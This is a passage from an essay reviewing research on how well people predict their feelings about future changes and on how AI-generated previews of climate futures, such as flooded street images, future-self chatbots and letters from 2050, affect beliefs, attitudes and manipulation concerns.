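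Schkade and Kahneman originally wanted to know how well people can predict the effect of a changed climate on future generations. They suspect that people will exaggerate the harm to well-being. The Electric Power Research Institute, which the American electricity industry supports, funded the study. A milder winter is also very different from a flooded house. Their survey gives Delta a reason to check its residents' predictions, but not to assume that a flood would hardly affect them.

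### What the question means

Suppose a researcher asks a Delta resident how happy she will be, in general, a year after the town moves. Because they have just been talking about the move, she may instead predict how she will feel when she thinks about it. A year later, the researcher asks how happy she is in general and doesn't mention the move. Even if her prediction was perfect, she will appear to have exaggerated the move's effect on her happiness.

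Levine and colleagues argue that this misunderstanding accounts for part of the impact bias. Three weeks before the 2008 American presidential election, they asked students to predict, on a scale from 1 to 9, how happy they would be just after an Obama victory. Supporters of his opponent, John McCain, predicted about 3. After Obama won, McCain supporters who rated their happiness in general were much happier than they had predicted, while those who rated their happiness about Obama's election were about as unhappy as predicted.

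In a second study, the researchers asked students how happy they would be "in general" after their candidate won, and then asked how they had interpreted the question. Depending on the wording of the options, 75% or 81% said they had thought it was about the election.

A third study tried to fix the problem. Students predicted how happy they would be, in general, during the week after they got an exam grade. One group answered only that question. The other first answered two more, which asked how happy they would be about the grade itself and whether it would affect their overall mood. These are the results for students who got a lower grade than they expected:

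| | Predicted happiness | Reported happiness | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Usual question | 4.42 | 6.36 | 1.94 |
| With the two extra questions | 5.40 | 6.03 | 0.63 |

Clarifying the question removed about two thirds of the gap. But asking students whether a grade would affect their overall mood might also have made them realise that the effect would probably be small. If so, some of the original error was a real mistake in prediction rather than a misunderstanding of the question.

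Levine and colleagues also combined 84 earlier studies. When people reported their general feelings some time after an event, they had overestimated the strength of those feelings by an average of 0.80 standard deviations. When they reported their feelings about the event immediately after it, the average error was almost zero.

Wilson and Gilbert replied in *The impact bias is alive and well* (2013) that the analysis left out contrary studies, misclassified others and included experiments designed to reduce the bias. In *Like Schrödinger's Cat, the Impact Bias Is Both Dead and Alive* (2013), Levine, Lench and colleagues report that these corrections raised the near-zero figure to 0.50. They dispute the corrections, and point out that they never denied that people overestimate how much events affect their general happiness. The remaining disagreement is mostly about how well people predict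 their feelings about the event itself.

The exchange also produced an experiment on when people rate their feelings. Some people read a summary of a newspaper article about a child's death and predicted how bad they would feel after reading the whole article. Their predictions averaged 4.92 on a nine-point scale. Others read the article itself. Those who rated their feelings immediately averaged 4.33, which wasn't significantly different from the predictions, while those who watched a neutral two-minute video before rating averaged 2.93. So a resident's feelings at the end of a flood film may poorly predict her feelings a few minutes later, let alone in 2060.

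Levine and colleagues' earlier paper describes a study that shows how both sides can be partly right. Participants kept electronic diaries of their feelings a few months before and a few months after the attacks of 11 September 2001. The diaries recorded similar feelings in both periods, but when researchers asked participants about the attacks, they reported intense anxiety, sadness and anger. Similarly, a Delta resident may be right that she will grieve whenever she thinks of the lost shore but wrong that she will be unhappy most of the time, so the council should ask her about both.

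### Ordinary days and later years

A simple model shows what a preview would need to include to correct these errors. Let *f* be how someone feels when she is thinking about a change, *g* how she feels the rest of the time, and *a* the share of her time that she spends thinking about it. Then:

average feeling = a × f + (1 − a) × g

Suppose a resident who has moved inland feels −3 on a scale from −5 to +5 when she thinks about the shore, and +2 otherwise. Just after the move, she thinks about the shore 60% of the time, and this share halves every year.

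| Time since the move | Time spent thinking about the shore | Average feeling |
|---|---|---|
| Just after | 60% | −1.0 |
| 1 year | 30% | 0.5 |
| 2 years | 15% | 1.25 |
| 5 years | 2% | 1.9 |

Her average over the first ten years is about 1.6. A film showing only the day she locked up her old house would suggest −3, and a film of her first month would suggest about −1. Neither film would be false, but she would need to see ordinary days to estimate *g* and later years to see how quickly *a* falls. She would also need to know whether the move had changed her ordinary days, for example by giving her a long commute. With chronic pain, *a* might stay high for decades because people keep noticing the pain.

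If Levine and colleagues are right, people already predict *f* fairly well. *f* is also the easiest part to film. So a very moving depiction of the loss may add little to what the resident knows and make her overestimate how often she will think about the loss.

Some evidence suggests that thinking about ordinary days makes predictions of feeling more accurate. As Levine and colleagues recount, Wilson and colleagues asked college football fans in 2000 to predict how happy they would be in the days after their team won or lost. The fans overestimated the effect, mainly because they overestimated how much they would think about the game, an error known as the focusing illusion. Fans who first wrote a detailed diary of how they expected to spend those days, including classes, meals and time with friends, made less extreme predictions, though they still overestimated. The diary was a preview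 that the fans wrote themselves, without pictures or AI, and the study covered only a football game and the few days after it.

Previews that compare options could easily make people's predictions of their feelings less accurate. Delta's four strategies differ in their dikes and in where people would live, but under all of them people would still cook, work, argue and go to the dentist. Pictures made to help residents choose will naturally show the differences. In the California study, students rated climate as more important to someone in the other region (3.28 on a five-point scale) than to someone in their own (3.06). A designer could try to counter this by showing a whole day under each strategy, including the hours that would be the same.

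Showing an ordinary day in a later year wouldn't settle everything. The two films described earlier both show a Tuesday ten years after a retreat, yet they left the resident with opposite preferences.

### Living through it or asking someone who has

A preview can let people live through a simulated future instead of describing it to them. Suppose a house behind a dike has a 1% chance of flooding each year. A simulation could take a resident through 30 years in a few minutes, and most of those years would be dry. That might correct an impression, left by a dramatic film, that flooding is a constant part of life behind a dike.

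But small samples are misleading about rare events. If the risk of a flood is 1% a year, there is a 74% chance (0.99³⁰) that the resident would see no flood in 30 simulated years. If she did see one, floods would have occurred in at least one year out of 30, more than three times the true rate. Simulated investment returns have the same problem with market crashes. Showing her 300 years would reduce the chance of seeing no flood to 5%, but few people would sit through that many. The designer could instead show the 30 years and also tell her the yearly risk.

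A film made to help a patient choose her future care raises a harder problem. Suppose a doctor shows a healthy woman a film of someone with advanced dementia and then asks what treatment she would want in that condition. If she had imagined mild forgetfulness, the film would correct a factual mistake. But it would show the patient only from the outside, and a few minutes of watching might leave her more like the students who had never known anyone with paraplegia than like the friends and relatives. If the film changed her choice, that wouldn't establish that she now predicted her feelings more accurately. If she later developed advanced dementia, she might be unable to tell anyone whether she had been right. (Whether a film's influence on such a choice is legitimate is a question for a later section.)

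People may predict their feelings about an experience better by asking someone who has had it than by imagining it. Gilbert and three colleagues tested this in two experiments in *The surprising power of neighborly advice* (2009). In the first, female students predicted how much they would enjoy a five-minute speed date. Some had information about the date itself, while others knew only how another student had reacted to it. In the second, 88 students predicted how they would feel about an evaluation by their peers. In both, students predicted their feelings more accurately when they knew only someone else's reaction.

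The participants and independent judges both expected the opposite. According to Time, people still preferred their own predictions even after seeing how poor those predictions were. So if a council offers residents both a film and interviews with people who have moved, residents may ignore the interviews, even though they are more useful.

Another person's report can be a more accurate guide to how someone will feel than her own prediction. Suppose that people who have moved out of a flood zone rate their lives at 6 out of 10 on average, with a standard deviation of 1.5. A resident predicts that she would rate her life at 3 if she moved. If her actual rating would be like that of a randomly chosen member of this group, the root mean square error of her prediction is √(3² + 1.5²), or about 3.4 points. Copying the rating of one randomly chosen person who moved would reduce the error to √(1.5²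 + 1.5²), or about 2.1 points, and using the average of 25 such people would reduce it to about 1.5.

Asking others works only if she resembles them, as with statistics about relocated towns. If people like her average 3 after moving, her own prediction was better than theirs. In Harvard Gazette's *Do you know what makes you happy?* (2009), Gilbert gives the general advice that people are "better off knowing how much someone else enjoyed it". The experiments support this advice for brief events among students at one university, but give weaker support for asking strangers about a move that will last for decades.

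They also don't directly support asking a language model to play someone who has moved. The students' advisers had actually been on the dates, whereas a character invented by a model is no evidence of how contented people are after moving. A model could instead summarise interviews with hundreds of people who have moved and find the ones most like the resident, which might be very useful.

### Talking to a simulated future self

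Researchers have also tested the chatbots, described earlier, that play the user's future self. *Future You* reports that talking to one reduced people's anxiety and negative emotions and increased their future self-continuity, which is how connected they feel to the person they will become. It also measured positive emotions, optimism, self-esteem and how much people consider future consequences. None of these measures tests whether people predict their feelings more accurately. Someone may feel less anxious because she has realised that her fears were exaggerated, or because a friendly chatbot has told her that everything turned out fine.

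Poonsiriwong and colleagues came closer to studying decisions by recruiting 192 Americans aged 18 to 28 who each named an important choice they were unsure about, such as whether to go to graduate school or start work. One group thought about the choice as they normally would. The others talked for about seven to ten minutes with one or more simulated future selves, who were 30 years older, had already made the choice and spoke in a copy of the participant's voice.

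The conversations seem to have changed some people's minds:

| What participants met | Change measured | With the future selves | Thinking alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only the self who chose A | Switched to A | 18.4% | 8.1% |
| Only the self who chose B | Switched to B | 15.4% | 5.3% |
| Both selves | Switched either way | 34.2% | 10.8% |
| Both, and one who chose a new option C | Chose a new option | 20.0% | 2.7% |

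The first two differences weren't statistically significant at the usual 5% level, but the other two were. The groups were small, though. The 20% is eight people out of 40, and the 2.7% is one out of 37. The comparison for option C is also biased against thinking alone, because the system suggested a new option to only one group. If someone is choosing between medicine and engineering and likes teaching, a one-line suggestion of becoming a bioengineering professor might have worked as well as a talking portrait.

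The future selves had no significant advantage on the psychological measures. People who had only thought about their choice also felt more connected to their future selves afterwards, and the average changes in inner conflict and sense of agency didn't differ significantly between groups. Participants who changed their decisions reported weaker intentions to follow through than those who didn't.

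These future selves speak from 30 years later, which might correct a mistaken prediction by drawing attention away from the first difficult months. But Poonsiriwong and colleagues designed the future selves' memories to show how each choice could lead to a good outcome, to help people picture "the best realistic version" of each path. People already tend to overestimate how happy success will make them, and a future self who has published 15 papers and got tenure could easily make this worse. The researchers recommend showing people several paths by default, but if every path ends well, seeing more of them won't help anyone judge how likely disappointment is.

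The participants also seem to have preferred the parts least likely to correct the focusing illusion. They valued the future self's account of achievements and overall satisfaction most, at 5.85 on average, while the emotional side received the lowest of the four ratings, 5.01. The emotional side was meant to include day-to-day feelings, such as contentment over morning coffee on the porch, which are closer to what a person needs to imagine to know how her days will feel. A developer who followed users' ratings to improve the system might therefore remove some of its most useful material.

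Poonsiriwong and colleagues call the future selves simulations, not prophecies, and acknowledge that they measured people's intentions rather than their actions. They didn't ask participants later whether they were satisfied, so the study doesn't show whether those who changed their minds chose better or worse than they would have without the simulations.

### How to test whether a preview helps

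No published experiment seems to have shown people an AI-made preview, recorded their predictions of their own feelings and then checked those predictions months or years later. One reason is that most people who face a big decision take only one of the options, and those who choose to move, for example, differ from those who stay.

A housing lottery avoids much of this problem. Before the draw, researchers could randomly give some students a preview of life in each dormitory, others written reports from current residents, and the rest only the usual brochure. Every student would predict, for each dormitory, how happy she would be in general and with the dormitory after a month and after a year. The lottery would then decide where she lived, and the researchers would compare her predictions for that dormitory with the happiness she later reported.

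About 175 students in each group would be enough to give the test an 80% chance of detecting a difference of 0.3 standard deviations in accuracy between two of the groups. The researchers could also split the preview group and show some students only moving-in day and others an ordinary Wednesday in February. This would test directly whether previewing ordinary days and later dates makes predictions more accurate.

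Researchers would also have to compare how happy the groups were at the end. A student who had watched a cheerful preview might be disappointed by her actual room, or might persuade herself that it was as nice as the preview. In the second case, her prediction would look accurate, but only because the preview had changed how she felt.

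## What vivid depictions of climate futures do to attitudes

Very few studies have tested whether previews help people predict their own feelings. Many more have tested whether depictions of climate change make people more worried about it or more willing to act, and their results conflict. Realistic pictures of disasters tend to frighten people without increasing support for climate policies much, while pictures of pleasant, car-free streets do seem to increase it somewhat.

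### Bringing climate change closer

Most of these depictions rest on the idea that climate change feels far away, a feeling psychologists call psychological distance. Powdthavee, Pataranutaporn and colleagues (2026), in *AI-Generated Letters from the Future*, list its four dimensions. A threat can seem distant because it lies in the future, will happen somewhere else, will happen to other people, or may not happen at all. A picture of a viewer's own street under water might reduce all four.

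Powdthavee and colleagues cite reviews that found inconsistent evidence for the theory. They also cite van Valkengoed and others, who argued in 2023 that most people already see climate change as real and immediate, and that those who see it as distant aren't necessarily less willing to act. Some people are also right to feel distant from a particular threat. For example, the sea won't reach a home 40 metres above it by 2100.

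### Two ways to flood a photograph

Researchers at Mila, an AI institute in Montreal, launched the website This Climate Does Not Exist in 2021. A user types in an address, and the site adds a flood, smog or wildfire smoke to the Google Street View photograph of it. The site suggests places the user is likely to care about, such as a childhood home (Tousignant, 2021, *This Climate Does Not Exist*).

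*ClimateGAN* (Schmidt, Luccioni and colleagues, 2021) describes how two neural networks add a flood to a photograph. The Masker estimates how far away everything in the photograph is, identifies the road, cars and buildings, and marks the pixels that water would cover. The Painter fills those pixels with water that reflects the sky and the houses, and the rest of the photograph stays the same.

Photographs of the same street before and during a flood are very rare, so the team built a virtual world of 1.5 square kilometres and flooded it with about a metre of water. They trained the Masker on about 20,000 images of this world and 5,540 photographs of real, unflooded places, and the Painter on 1,200 photographs of real floods.

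ClimateGAN uses only the photograph, not the height of the land or the distance to the sea, so it can depict a flooded house on a hill as convincingly as one in Delta. The user can't choose the depth of the water. *Visualizing the Consequences of Climate Change Using Cycle-Consistent Adversarial Networks* (2019) describes an earlier prototype from the same team, which used a climate model's prediction of whether a place would flood in 2050. The team also wanted to add "decision knobs" so that viewers could make choices and see how the consequences changed, which ClimateGAN doesn't let them do.

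FloodVision, which the American nonprofit Climate Central launched in 2023, uses local data. Climate Central's *FloodVision* describes a vehicle that drives along coastal streets and uses four cameras, a laser scanner and GPS to measure the height of what the cameras see. AI then adds water to the images up to the level in a local flood projection, and the level can be adjusted for different scenarios. Climate Central says the images show the water level to the centimetre, but this is only how precisely the software draws a given level, and the projection is much less certain. Climate Central also calls its earlier flood pictures some of its most effective communication tools, but cites no study of their effects.

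### Fear and resistance

*Realistic AI-generated climate disaster images decrease support for climate action* (Bünzli and Eppler, 2026) reports three experiments with a total of 2,580 Americans. Everyone read a short call for climate action. In the first two experiments, with 534 and 552 people, some saw only the text, while others also saw either a simple illustration or a realistic AI-generated image of a disaster. Participants then used seven-point scales to rate their emotions, how much they felt the message threatened their freedom, and how willing they were to make personal sacrifices for climate action.

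The realistic images increased fear, sadness, guilt and despair by about one point, and the simple illustrations increased them by less. The realistic images also made people feel that someone was trying to restrict their freedom. People who felt this way showed more reactance (anger and counter-arguing in response to pressure), and those who showed more reactance were less willing to make sacrifices.

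Bünzli and Eppler's statistical model roughly estimates how these responses offset each other. In the first experiment, realistic images raised negative emotions by 1.05 points, and each point of emotion was associated with 0.43 points more willingness, for a gain of 0.45. The images also raised the perceived threat to freedom by 0.83 points. Each point of threat was associated with 0.54 points more reactance, and each point of reactance with 0.70 points less willingness, for a loss of 0.31 (0.83 × 0.54 × 0.70). Only the images were randomised, so the later links in each chain are correlations. Average willingness was 4.5 with the realistic image, 4.6 with the illustration and 4.2 with text alone, and the difference between the realistic image and the text wasn't statistically significant. The second experiment found no significant differences in willingness either.

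The third experiment, with 1,494 people, tested whether it matters where people think an image came from. One group saw only text, another saw a realistic image from the second experiment, and a third saw the same image labeled as AI-generated. The researchers asked people in the second group whether they thought the image was a photograph.

| | Average willingness to make sacrifices (1–7) |
|---|---|
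| Text only | 4.8 |
| Image, taken for a photograph | 4.9 |
| Image, AI origin suspected | 4.3 |
| Image, labelled as AI-generated | 4.6 |

The paper's title refers to the "suspected" group's 4.3, which was significantly lower than the figures for text alone and for people who took the image for a photograph. But the researchers couldn't randomise what people believed about the image, and the "suspected" group includes people who were unsure. Someone who dislikes climate campaigns may be quicker to suspect a fake, so her unwillingness could explain her suspicion rather than result from it.

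The paper's figures give some reason to think this happened. For people who suspected AI, the model implies a gain of about 0.35 points from emotion and losses of 0.24 from reactance and 0.17 from reduced trust in the sender. These effects nearly cancel out, yet the group scored 0.5 points below the text-only group. Either the images put people off in some other way, or many of these people were less willing to begin with.

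A fairer test compares everyone who saw the unlabelled image with everyone who saw only text. If about 500 people saw the unlabelled image, including the 148 who took it for a photograph, their average was about 4.5, which is 0.3 below text alone. The image therefore probably did some harm in this experiment. But the same images had no significant effect in the second experiment, and realistic images scored 0.3 above text in the first. Together, the three experiments give good reason to doubt that realistic disaster images help, and weaker reason to think they do harm.

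The images also weren't fully photorealistic. They had the dramatic lighting typical of AI-generated pictures at the time, and pictures from newer generators might arouse less suspicion. But people who get used to convincing fakes may start to doubt real photographs, so Bünzli and Eppler suggest that campaigners consider labelling those too.

They also note that scholars have called for AI images to carry labels. In their experiment, labelling seems not to have reduced willingness, which was 4.6 with the label and about 4.5 without it. By contrast, Verdi, Moeini-Jazani and Schwarz (2025), in *Seeing Is Believing?*, found in four studies of environmental appeals that telling people AI had made the content lowered their perception of climate risk and sharply reduced their financial and other support. People inferred that the advertisement was inauthentic, and that the organisation was manipulative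 and less committed to its cause. An organisation that discloses its use of AI images may therefore lose support, though the two papers' results differ on how much.

### Letters from a future child

Powdthavee and colleagues tested whether a story would work better than a plain report. They recruited American parents with a child aged 15 or under and randomly assigned them to one of three messages. Each message used projections from the same climate simulator to describe two versions of 2050, one in which society had acted on climate change and one in which it had done little. The first was a formal report. The second was an AI-written letter from a stranger living in 2050. The third was a letter from the parent's child, which the AI wrote using the child's name, age, gender and location.

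Parents who read either letter felt more empathy with people living in 2050, by 0.63 points for the stranger's letter and 0.54 for the child's. But neither letter changed support for a package of climate policies, which stayed within 0.05 points of the report group's on a seven-point scale. Parents could also donate a 50-cent bonus to a charity that plants trees. Donations were three to four percentage points higher among those who had read a letter, but this difference could be due to chance. The data are also consistent with an increase of nine or ten points, so the study is stronger evidence against a large effect on policy support than against a useful effect on donations.

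The experiment compared the letters with a report about the same two futures, so although the letters worked no better than the report, they may still have had some effect. Parents who read the letters also did not rate the future as more vivid than parents who read the report did.

Another weakness is that the analysis, as preregistered, included only the 1,654 parents who opened both futures, out of 2,422 who passed the quality checks. If the three groups started out equal in size, about 82% of the report group remained, compared with 64% of those given a stranger's letter and 59% of those given their child's. The parents who remained in the letter groups may have cared more about climate change from the start, which would make the letters look more persuasive than they were. Even so, the letters had no detectable effect on policy support.

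The researchers also looked at how likely parents thought each future was, although they hadn't planned this analysis. Parents who had read a letter rated the good future as less likely, by 0.42 points for the stranger's letter and 0.30 for the child's. Perhaps a warm account of a world that has solved the problem sounds too good to be true. Parents who thought the good future less likely were also less supportive of the policies, which may have offset some of the effect of the added empathy.

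### Flooded homes and streets without cars

Other experiments have had better results. In a 2023 talk summarised by Policy Commons, the political scientist Erick Lachapelle reported on a pilot in Quebec and a preregistered experiment with 1,616 people in Canada and 2,565 in the United States. Seeing AI-generated images of their own homes flooded made people more afraid and worried, made them expect more harm from climate change and flooding, and increased their intentions to reduce emissions and to prepare. Some of the effects lasted more than three weeks, unusually long for a study of this kind. The summary doesn't include effect sizes, and Lachapelle was a collaborator on This Climate Does Not Exist, so an independent replication would be valuable.

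In *AI-generated visuals of car-free US cities help improve support for sustainable policies*, Dubey, Hardy and colleagues (2024) used pictures of a solution instead of a disaster. About 1,500 Americans read about a hypothetical bill to expand public transport, widen pavements and build bus and bike lanes. They saw photographs of well-known streets as they are now, followed by either a description, a cartoon-like illustration or a realistic AI-generated image of each street after the change. The researchers didn't tell them that AI had made the images.

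| | Text | Simple illustration | AI image |
|---|---|---|---|
| Support for the bill, everyone (1–10) | 5.4 | 6.0 | 6.4 |
| Support for the bill, Republicans (1–10) | 3.7 | 3.5 | 4.8 |
| Republicans willing to sign a petition | 17.6% | 16.7% | 32.5% |

The realistic images raised support by a full point, and the simple illustrations raised it by more than half a point. The results for Republicans are striking because Republicans usually oppose such policies, but the groups had only 72 to 102 people each. A second, preregistered study with different images also found higher overall support. The pattern among Republicans was similar, but not all of the differences were significant.

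Campaigners have reported even larger changes. Possible's *Car free visions of areas in London, Paris, and New York* reports polls on pedestrianising particular districts. After people saw a picture of the plan, support rose from 49% to 72% in London, from 58% to 69% in Paris and from 60% to 74% in New York. But the pollsters asked the same people before and after showing them the picture, and some may have guessed which answer the campaign wanted.

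### Maps that reassured people

A map is the simplest preview of a flood, but it can have the opposite effect from the one its makers intend. In *Sea-level rise maps can decrease risk perceptions in coastal communities*, Mildenberger, Marlon and colleagues summarise an experiment they published in 2024. They surveyed people in four US coastal areas who lived near the edge of the zone projected to flood from sea-level rise by 2100. According to Coast Reporter's *Are sea level rise maps sinking people's belief in climate change?*, more than 1,000 people took part, and a random half saw an aerial map of their neighbourhood with their own house marked.

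Worry about being harmed fell by 0.50 points on a four-point scale among people whose homes were just outside the flood zone, which makes sense because the map showed their homes staying dry. But it also fell, by 0.33 points, among people whose homes were inside the zone.

Some participants in California instead learned how flooded roads would lengthen their commutes, by up to 20 minutes in some neighbourhoods. This increased perceived harm by 0.23 points, even though the information was also about the end of the century. Mildenberger's explanation is that a map focuses people on one narrow harm, water in their own house decades from now, and distracts them from everything else the sea would disrupt. An earlier experiment with 2,201 people in the San Francisco Bay Area fits this account. According to a policy brief from the 2035 Initiative, maps reduced concern mainly among people who already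 accepted climate science, and who may have been thinking about those wider disruptions before they saw the map.

After seeing the map, residents inside the flood zone worried less about themselves but were more supportive of flood insurance and flood-control infrastructure. They weren't more supportive of limiting development in flood zones, and Delta's managed retreat would be a far more drastic form of that.

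Andrew Pershing, Climate Central's director of climate science, told Coast Reporter that maps are still valuable to planners and other "power users". But he acknowledged that the public can misread them, and that even a light shade of blue might suggest shallow water.

### Why the results differ

The contrast between depictions of harm and depictions of solutions is probably the most important one. Bünzli and Eppler found that people's perception of climate risk was high whether or not they had seen an image, so another picture of a disaster could add little. The same seems to have been true in Spain, where Rodon, Guinjoan and Estruch-Garcia (2026), in *The limits of alarm*, showed about 3,000 people a graph of projected warming, ranging from 1.5°C with 15% more extreme weather events to 4°C with 200% more. People who saw the worst projection were no more willing to support or pay for climate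 policies than those who saw the mildest. A second survey of about 4,000 people, which varied the type of disaster, found no consistent effect either.

People who already believe that climate change is harmful may lack a clear idea of what a policy would give them. Dubey and colleagues' images provided one, and people who saw them were more likely to think that the bill would improve their lives. But no study covered here has tested pictures of harm and pictures of solutions with the same street and the same policy, so the contrast could also be due to other differences between the experiments.

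Familiar places may matter too. Lachapelle's participants saw their own homes, while Bünzli and Eppler's saw fictional cities or cities they might never have visited. But the sea-level maps reduced concern even though they also marked people's own homes. The difference may be the viewpoint, since a street-level picture shows water at the front door and an aerial map shows a dot in a blue area. *Analyzing impact of climate flooding images and political cues in news coverage* (Peters, 2024) found that real photographs of flooded houses in news stories also made Americans see such flooding as more of a threat. Among the letters, the one from a parent's own child worked no better than the one from a stranger.

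People may also react differently to an image they made themselves. Bünzli and Eppler cite a project in which participants used AI to depict disasters in places that mattered to them, and responded with sadness, reflection and curiosity rather than reactance. That seems plausible, because someone who enters her own address into a website has little reason to feel that a campaigner forced the picture on her. But people who join such a project may also be more open to its message than a random sample. Bünzli and Eppler suspect that if a campaign sent someone a picture of her own house under water, she might feel even more manipulated than by a picture of a fictional city.

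Finally, the experiments measured different things, and most measured only what people said. A rating of fear, an intention to prepare for floods and a vote for higher taxes are very different outcomes, and a depiction could easily change how afraid people say they are without changing how they vote. The parents in the letters experiment made a choice with real money, but only 50 cents was at stake.

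Even experiencing a real flood doesn't guarantee that people will act. Alkon (2026), in *Floods and public perceptions of climate change*, reports that concern about climate change is 17.4 percentage points more common among people who have experienced a flood in the past five years than among those who haven't. The two groups may differ in other ways, and the finding is about worry rather than action.

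### Persuasion and accuracy

People who make these depictions usually want to persuade. Victor Schmidt, who led the work on ClimateGAN, said in The Next Web's *AI project brings the climate crisis to your home* (2021) that his team wanted to "trigger and leverage emotions towards actions". A council that previews its options should care more about whether residents end up with accurate beliefs than whether they are persuaded, and a depiction can achieve one without the other.

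Suppose that half of a town's residents live on a hill, where the chance of a flood by 2060 is zero, and half live by the river, where it is 40%. At first everybody guesses 20%, so every guess is wrong by 20 points. The council then tries one of two previews:

| | Guess on the hill | Guess by the river | Average guess | Average error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before | 20% | 20% | 20% | 20 points |
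| Frightening picture | 40% | 40% | 40% | 20 points |
| Dull map | 5% | 35% | 20% | 5 points |

The map brought both the people on the hill and the people by the river close to the truth, while the picture misled the people on the hill as much as it helped the people by the river. A researcher who measured only average concern would wrongly conclude that the picture worked and the map didn't. ClimateGAN's pictures are likely to have the same effect as that picture, because the program can show any house flooded.

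Few of the studies measured anything that could distinguish these effects. In Mildenberger and colleagues' experiment, the people just outside the flood zone may have become more accurate when they stopped worrying. Those inside it seem to have become less accurate, though a 60-year-old could reasonably conclude that a flood in 2100 won't harm her personally. The experiment measured how much harm people expected, and there is no correct answer to compare their answers with. Another study of sea-level maps, described by PreventionWeb, suggests that homeowners of both parties may have rejected the idea that rising seas would reduce the value of their homes because they stood to lose money if it were true. If so, a clearer map might not have persuaded them.

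The same problem arises with the letters. They made the good future seem less likely, which made parents' expectations more accurate if they had been too hopeful about 2050, but less accurate if they had already been too gloomy. Dubey and colleagues' participants rated the images 8.4 out of 10 for helping them imagine the bill's outcomes, compared with 7.0 for text. But these ratings don't show that they imagined the outcomes correctly, and none of the images showed what the bill would cost.

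Disclosing that a charity's advertisement uses an AI-generated image could make viewers' estimates of the danger of climate change more accurate, even if it lowers them. How the advertisement was made has no bearing on the danger itself, but it does affect whether the image is evidence. A photograph of a flooded street is evidence that the street flooded. If a viewer had counted an AI-generated image as the same kind of evidence, the label would correct her mistake.

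An image can also match a projection and still mislead. Payne, a reporter for Georgia Public Broadcasting, illustrated an article about FloodVision with a picture of a museum on St. Simons Island in a 2050 flood. According to the caption, a flood like this would have a 1% chance of happening in any given year, but the picture shows only the water. *Beyond the Blue Blob* (2021) recommends depicting sea level rise separately from storm surge, because pictures that combine the two tend to show the worst storm on top of a very high sea. In Delta's flood scenario, too, most of the water came from the tide and storm surge.

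FloodVision would be well suited to testing whether pictures of flooding make people's expectations more accurate. Climate Central has local flood projections, and it has estimates of how high water would have to rise to enter individual buildings, with an average error of about 30 centimetres. It could ask residents how likely their house is to flood by 2050, show the pictures to a random half of them, ask everyone again, and see which group's answers moved closer to the projections.

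## When a preview informs and when it manipulates

A picture of a flood doesn't show how likely the flood is, so viewers have to guess, and they may judge by how easily they can imagine it. Psychologists call this the availability heuristic. It often works, because common events tend to come to mind easily, but a film can make a rare event just as easy to imagine.

### How a true depiction misleads

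Imagining an outcome can make it seem more likely, though it doesn't always do so. In *The Effect of Imagining an Event on Expectations for the Event*, Carroll (1978) asked 97 students before the 1976 American presidential election to imagine either Jimmy Carter or Gerald Ford winning. Those who imagined Carter winning thought his victory was more likely than the other group did, although neither group had learned anything new about the election. In a second experiment, 93 students imagined a good or a bad season for a champion college football team. Those who imagined a good season were more likely to predict an invitation to a major end-of-season game, but the two groups' predictions of the team's record didn't differ.

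Added detail can have a similar effect. In 1982, Tversky and Kahneman asked 245 students at the University of British Columbia about disasters in the following year. Half estimated the chance of a flood somewhere in North America that would drown more than 1,000 people, and their average was 2.2%. The other half estimated the chance of an earthquake in California causing such a flood, and their average was 3.1%. The second event is a case of the first, so it can't be more likely. *Extensional Versus Intuitive Reasoning* (Tversky and Kahneman, 1983) also reports this error among people at a forecasting congress, most of them professional analysts. They gave a break in relations between the United States and the Soviet Union a 0.14% chance on its own and a 0.47% chance when the question added a Russian invasion of Poland.

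Each person saw only one version, so the earthquake may have reminded students of a cause that the others had overlooked. If so, the detail would have helped them imagine something they had missed, which is what a preview should do. But in another problem the same students answered both questions, and 65% of them thought that more men were over 55 *and* had had a heart attack than had had a heart attack at all, which can't be true because everyone in the first group is also in the second.

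A language model can easily add plausible detail to a story. Suppose a letter from 2060 describes how Delta's retreat succeeded in ten steps: the council votes for it, the province pays, enough households accept, and so on. If each step has a 90% chance of happening once the earlier ones have happened, the chance that all ten happen is 0.9¹⁰, or about 35%, but a reader who finds every step believable may well believe the whole story.

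The retreat is nearly twice as likely to fail as to succeed, but no single story of failure looks likely. The chance that it fails at the first step is 10%, and that it gets through nine steps and fails at the tenth is about 4%. If residents asked an AI for the most likely story, it would correctly describe the retreat succeeding. Tversky and Kahneman warn that scenarios favour a plan's success in this way, because a plan can fail in many ways that are each improbable. They recommend using scenarios to stimulate the imagination and show that something could happen, but not as the main way to judge how likely it is.

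### How much vividness persuades

Vivid messages seem to be only modestly more persuasive than dull ones on average, though many campaigners assume the difference is large. Blondé and Girandola (2016), in *Revealing the elusive effects of vividness*, combined 43 experiments with 7,575 participants, most of them students. Some experiments compared photographs with diagrams, for example, and others compared personal testimony with neutral information. On average, vividness moved attitudes towards the message by 0.31 standard deviations and intentions by 0.39. Without the most extreme results, these figures fell to 0.17 and 0.22.

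With an effect of 0.17 standard deviations, a randomly chosen person who saw the vivid version would have a more favourable attitude than a randomly chosen person who saw the dull version about 55% of the time, compared with 50% if vividness did nothing. That is a small effect, but it could decide a close vote. If a town was evenly split and everyone's support rose by 0.17 standard deviations, 57% would be in favour.

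The true average may be even smaller, because Blondé and Girandola had to leave out studies that reported non-significant results without the figures behind them. Results also varied widely, and in some experiments vividness made a message less persuasive, perhaps by distracting people from the argument. Vividness changed attitudes more when the topic was positive, which fits the finding that pictures of car-free streets persuade people more than pictures of disasters.

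### Three accounts of manipulation

Accusing a council of manipulating residents is more serious than saying it misled them by accident, and philosophers disagree about what counts as manipulation.

Suppose Delta's council wants residents to vote for managed retreat. It could show everyone a film about a real flood victim who spent a night trapped in her attic. It could publish a map of each house's yearly chance of flooding. Or it could have an AI read each resident's conversations with a chatbot and make a film about what that resident fears most. If a resident had told the chatbot that she dreads dying alone and unnoticed, her film would show her dying that way.

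One of the main accounts in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018) is that manipulation bypasses reason. Strictly, this means changing what people do without any input from their deliberation, as subliminal advertising supposedly does. Almost no influence works that way, and none of the council's previews do, because residents can still think about them before they vote. In a looser sense, any non-rational influence bypasses reason. Both films would then be manipulative, and the map would be only if its colours swayed people. But this sense is so broad that graphic warnings about smoking, and even dressing up for a job interview, would also be manipulation.

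Daniel Susser, Beate Roessler and Helen Nissenbaum define manipulation as hidden influence, which people aren't aware of and "couldn't easily become aware of". Anyone can see that the film about the flood victim is meant to be moving, though a viewer may not notice that it has also raised her estimate of the risk. The map's purpose and numbers are easy to see. The personalised film is the clearest case of manipulation, because the resident doesn't know that her neighbour saw a different film or why hers was about dying alone. This definition leaves out nagging and guilt trips, which are obvious to their targets but which most people still call manipulative.

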